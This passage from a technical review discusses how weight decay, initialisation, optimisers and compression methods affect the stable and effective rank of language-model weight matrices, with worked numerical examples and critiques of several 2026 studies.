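The best candidate is the kind of matrix. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. As with the stacked linear layers described earlier, penalising the squared entries of the two factors therefore favours a low-rank product. Kobayashi and colleagues work out the effect in a linear model with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Let s be a singular value of the best fit without a penalty, and λ the strength of the penalty:

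- If one matrix does the fitting, s becomes s/(1 + λ).
- If a product of two matrices does it, s becomes s − λ, or zero if s is less than λ.

Suppose the best fit has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and λ is 0.2. In a single matrix, they shrink to 0.83, 0.42 and 0.08, and the effective rank stays at 2.29. In the product, they shrink to 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the effective rank falls to 1.80.

The unembedding matrix is not part of such a pair, so this mechanism gives no reason for its rank to fall or rise. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that weight decay stops any one direction from dominating. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives some support from a small network that is not a language model. With AdamW, weight decay lowered the first layer's largest singular value from 261 to 203 and raised its effective rank from 98 to 105. The reported sizes imply that its stable rank rose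 from about 23 to 26.

A direct test would track the unembedding matrix and the attention products in the same models while varying only weight decay. The only weight matrix Kulkarni and colleagues examined was the unembedding matrix.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that low rank in the attention products could damage language models, and that using a different weight decay strength for attention layers had advantages. Yet strong decay can also help a model learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different decay strengths, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning.

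With 20 training tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual default, gave the best results after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3, even though 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. If decay lowered the rank of the attention products here too, the models that adapted best had lower-rank products, which would be evidence against the idea that high weight rank preserves the ability to learn. But strong decay also reduced overfitting and made the models' internal features easier to separate, so rank is only one possible reason for the gain.

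### Falling stable rank and exploding gradients

Training a large language model sometimes fails suddenly, when the gradients grow out of control and the loss shoots up. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in a model with 5 million parameters and 24 layers. Around step 20,000, the stable rank of the early layers' weight matrices dropped sharply as the layers' Jacobians became more aligned, and then the gradients exploded. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in its input change its output. Two neighbouring layers are aligned if the first produces its strongest output along the direction that the second amplifies most.

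Their explanation has three steps:

1. If a weight matrix keeps the same sum of squared entries, its largest singular value rises as its stable rank falls. It doubles, for example, when the stable rank falls from 16 to 4.
2. Larger singular values let each layer amplify changes more. If every Jacobian has a largest singular value of at least M and every neighbouring pair has an alignment of at least a, the L layers together amplify some change by at least (aM)^L / a.
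3. Gradients pass back through the same layers, so they grow as well, provided that they also line up with the strong directions.

For 24 layers with M = 1.5, the formula in step 2 gives 0.13 if a is 0.6 but about 99 if a is 0.8, so a moderate increase in alignment can turn shrinking signals into exploding ones.

The formula is exact if every Jacobian has rank 1, but otherwise it can fail with three or more layers. Suppose the middle layer stretches two perpendicular directions by 2 and 1.9. The layers before and after it have rank 1 and a largest singular value of 2, and the direction of each is at 45 degrees to the middle layer's strongest direction. With a = 0.71, the formula gives a lower bound of 4 on the amplification. But if the outer layers' directions are on opposite sides of the strongest direction, the contributions of the two middle directions nearly cancel, and the amplification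 is only 0.2. The argument therefore requires one direction to dominate in each layer.

The first step is also weaker for attention and feed-forward layers. Ren and colleagues prove only that a low stable rank raises an upper limit on amplification in these layers, so the amplification itself may not rise. They present the mechanism as sufficient for failure but do not claim that it explains every failure.

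Every 100 steps, their remedy, MSign, sets all the singular values of each chosen weight matrix to the same value. It resembles FIRE, described earlier, but keeps the sum of squared entries unchanged. In the matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, all 100 become 1.41.

Ren and colleagues tested MSign on four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, including one that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. All four failed with AdamW alone, after about 2,000 to 50,000 steps, but none failed with MSign.

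In the two smaller models, applying MSign to only the attention matrices prevented failure, but applying it to only the feed-forward matrices did not. Applying it to both gave the best predictions. Applying MSign every 10 to 10,000 steps also worked, but every 100,000 steps was too infrequent. In the three larger models, MSign reduced training speed by 5% to 7%, much more than the extra arithmetic alone would, because it interrupts optimised computations and requires communication between processors.

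This is strong evidence that changing the spectrum can prevent these failures. But MSign also lowers the largest singular value, so the evidence doesn't show that stable rank is the cause. A method that only capped the largest singular value might also prevent the failures.

### Recent changes give an earlier warning

The stable rank of the weights themselves can also fail to reveal a fault. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately reduced the numerical precision of part of the attention calculation while training a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss began to rise near step 19,000. At step 15,000, the stable rank of the attention weights was still 96% of its value in a healthy run, but the stable rank of the change in those weights over the previous 500 steps had fallen to 51%.

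The fault produces errors that tend to point in the same directions. Over n examples, these errors grow in proportion to n, while random errors grow only in proportion to √n. The pattern therefore appears in recent changes before it is large enough to show in the accumulated weights.

With a milder fault, the change in the product of the query and key matrices gave the best signal. Shortly before the loss rose, an entropy measure of that change's spectrum was 26% lower than in the healthy run, compared with 17% lower for the two matrices taken together but not multiplied. Normal updates can also have low rank, so detecting these differences required a healthy run for comparison, which engineers training a new large model may not have.

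### Initialisation sets the starting point

How a weight matrix's rank changes during training depends on the size of its initial random values. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the standard scale, a standard deviation of 1/√d, with a smaller one of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. The stable rank in the first layer started high and declined slowly with the standard scale, but dropped steeply and then climbed with the smaller one.

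For example, a random 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has a stable rank of about 512 at both the standard scale and the small scale. At the standard scale, its largest singular value is about 2, so adding a rank-1 update with a singular value of 1 leaves the stable rank almost unchanged. At the small scale, the largest singular value is about 0.04, so the same update dominates the matrix and lowers its stable rank to about 2.

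Small initialisation lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking benefit to the architecture, where a constant in the normalisation layers hid the smaller scale and attention tended to concentrate too heavily on the first token. After they corrected both problems, small initialisation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 22.5 to 25.0. Making the initial weights even smaller worsened the loss.

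They think that starting with simple, low-rank structure pushes the model towards general rules rather than memorisation. This remains a hypothesis because they did not vary how the rank changes independently of the initial scale. Still, the result means a low stable rank early in training can be normal, so stopping training at every steep fall would cut off some of these better models.

### Lowering the rank to compress a model

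The most practical use of rank is compression. Storing a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix as the product of two thin matrices saves space only if the rank is below 500. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so it does not favour removing directions with small singular values. Spectral weight decay, which Andriianov and colleagues developed, subtracts the same amount from each instead. If ordinary decay reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.99, it reduces one of 0.05 to 0.0495, whereas subtracting 0.01 from both reduces the smaller one to 0.04.

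In a model with 257 million parameters, spectral weight decay cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17, while the loss rose by 1.10%. Andriianov and colleagues also compressed a 500-million-parameter model, allowing its loss to be up to 4% higher than that of the best uncompressed model. Within that limit, they could compress the model 1.89-fold after spectral weight decay, compared with 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. The compressed model also ran 1.18 times as fast, but only on large batches.

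Applying the penalty during a short fine-tuning stage, after ordinary training, raised the loss much more at the same effective rank than applying it earlier. It is therefore harder to remove directions from a trained model than to train the model to work without them.

Truncating matrices to their effective rank preserved quality in the model's inner layers, but sharply damaged the model when applied to the token embeddings or the unembedding matrix. Spectral weight decay also barely changed the ranks of these two matrices. These results are a reason for caution about using the unembedding matrix to judge the capacity of a whole model.

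Stable rank depends little on a matrix's small singular values, but it may still help compare models. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and looked for formulas that predict the loss of accuracy on language tasks. One of the best formulas multiplies the average stable rank by the fraction of parameters kept.

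For ASVD, a compression method that takes the model's typical activations into account, predictions for held-out cases correlated with the actual damage at 0.89 in attention layers and 0.84 in feed-forward layers. For the other three methods, the best formulas reached only 0.47 to 0.56 in attention layers. They also largely failed to predict how much worse the models became at predicting text, with a correlation of at most 0.09 when Xu combined the layer types. Xu tried more than 60 formulas and reported the best for each case, so even the high correlations are probably somewhat inflated.

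Xu's explanation for the formula is doubtful. It treats the product as the amount of compression multiplied by the matrix's resistance to compression, but the first factor is the share of parameters kept, not removed. Keeping more parameters should reduce the damage, so the predicted damage should fall as the product rises. A higher stable rank would then also predict less damage, whereas a matrix that resists compression should suffer more.

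Xu also shows that keeping only k directions of a matrix with stable rank s loses at least a fraction 1 − k/s of the summed squared singular values. This bound is informative only if k is smaller than s. The matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99. Keeping 50 directions loses 25% of the sum, but the bound is negative.

### Low rank from the start, and the choice of optimiser

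A model can also have low-rank weights throughout training. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, replaced every weight matrix except the embeddings with a product ABᵀ whose rank was at most a quarter of the width. Their model with 454 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary one with 780 million after the same amount of computation. High rank is therefore not essential for a good loss, even early in training. The smaller model did have one advantage in this comparison, because it needs less computation per token and can train on more text with the same total computation.

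Training a weight matrix as a product of two factors is unstable with AdamW. The factors can be rescaled without changing their product, so one can grow very large, and a small step in the other then changes the product a lot. In the layer that Janson and colleagues tracked, the largest singular value of each update to the product was 10 to 30 times as high as in an ordinary model.

Their optimiser, Spectron, builds on Muon, which makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal. Spectron also divides the step by 1 plus the sum of the largest singular values of A and B, which keeps the largest singular value of the change in their product below the learning rate. In a 94-million-parameter model, the largest singular value of the weights grew explosively under AdamW, moderately under Muon and little under Spectron.

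Muon moves the weights equally far along strong and weak gradient directions, while Adam scales each entry separately, so one might expect Muon to produce higher rank. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, a matrix that depends on the weights always has higher effective rank with Muon than with Adam at the same loss. Its effective rank is also higher with Muon than with ordinary gradient descent, but the proof covers only losses above a certain level.

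An optimiser's settings can affect rank as much as its type. In the small network from *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, AdamW gave effective ranks from 95 to 118 depending on a small constant that limits its steps, while gradient descent gave 115. Runs with the same effective learning rate had similar results regardless of optimiser. A difference in rank between models trained with Adam and Muon could therefore be partly due to step size.
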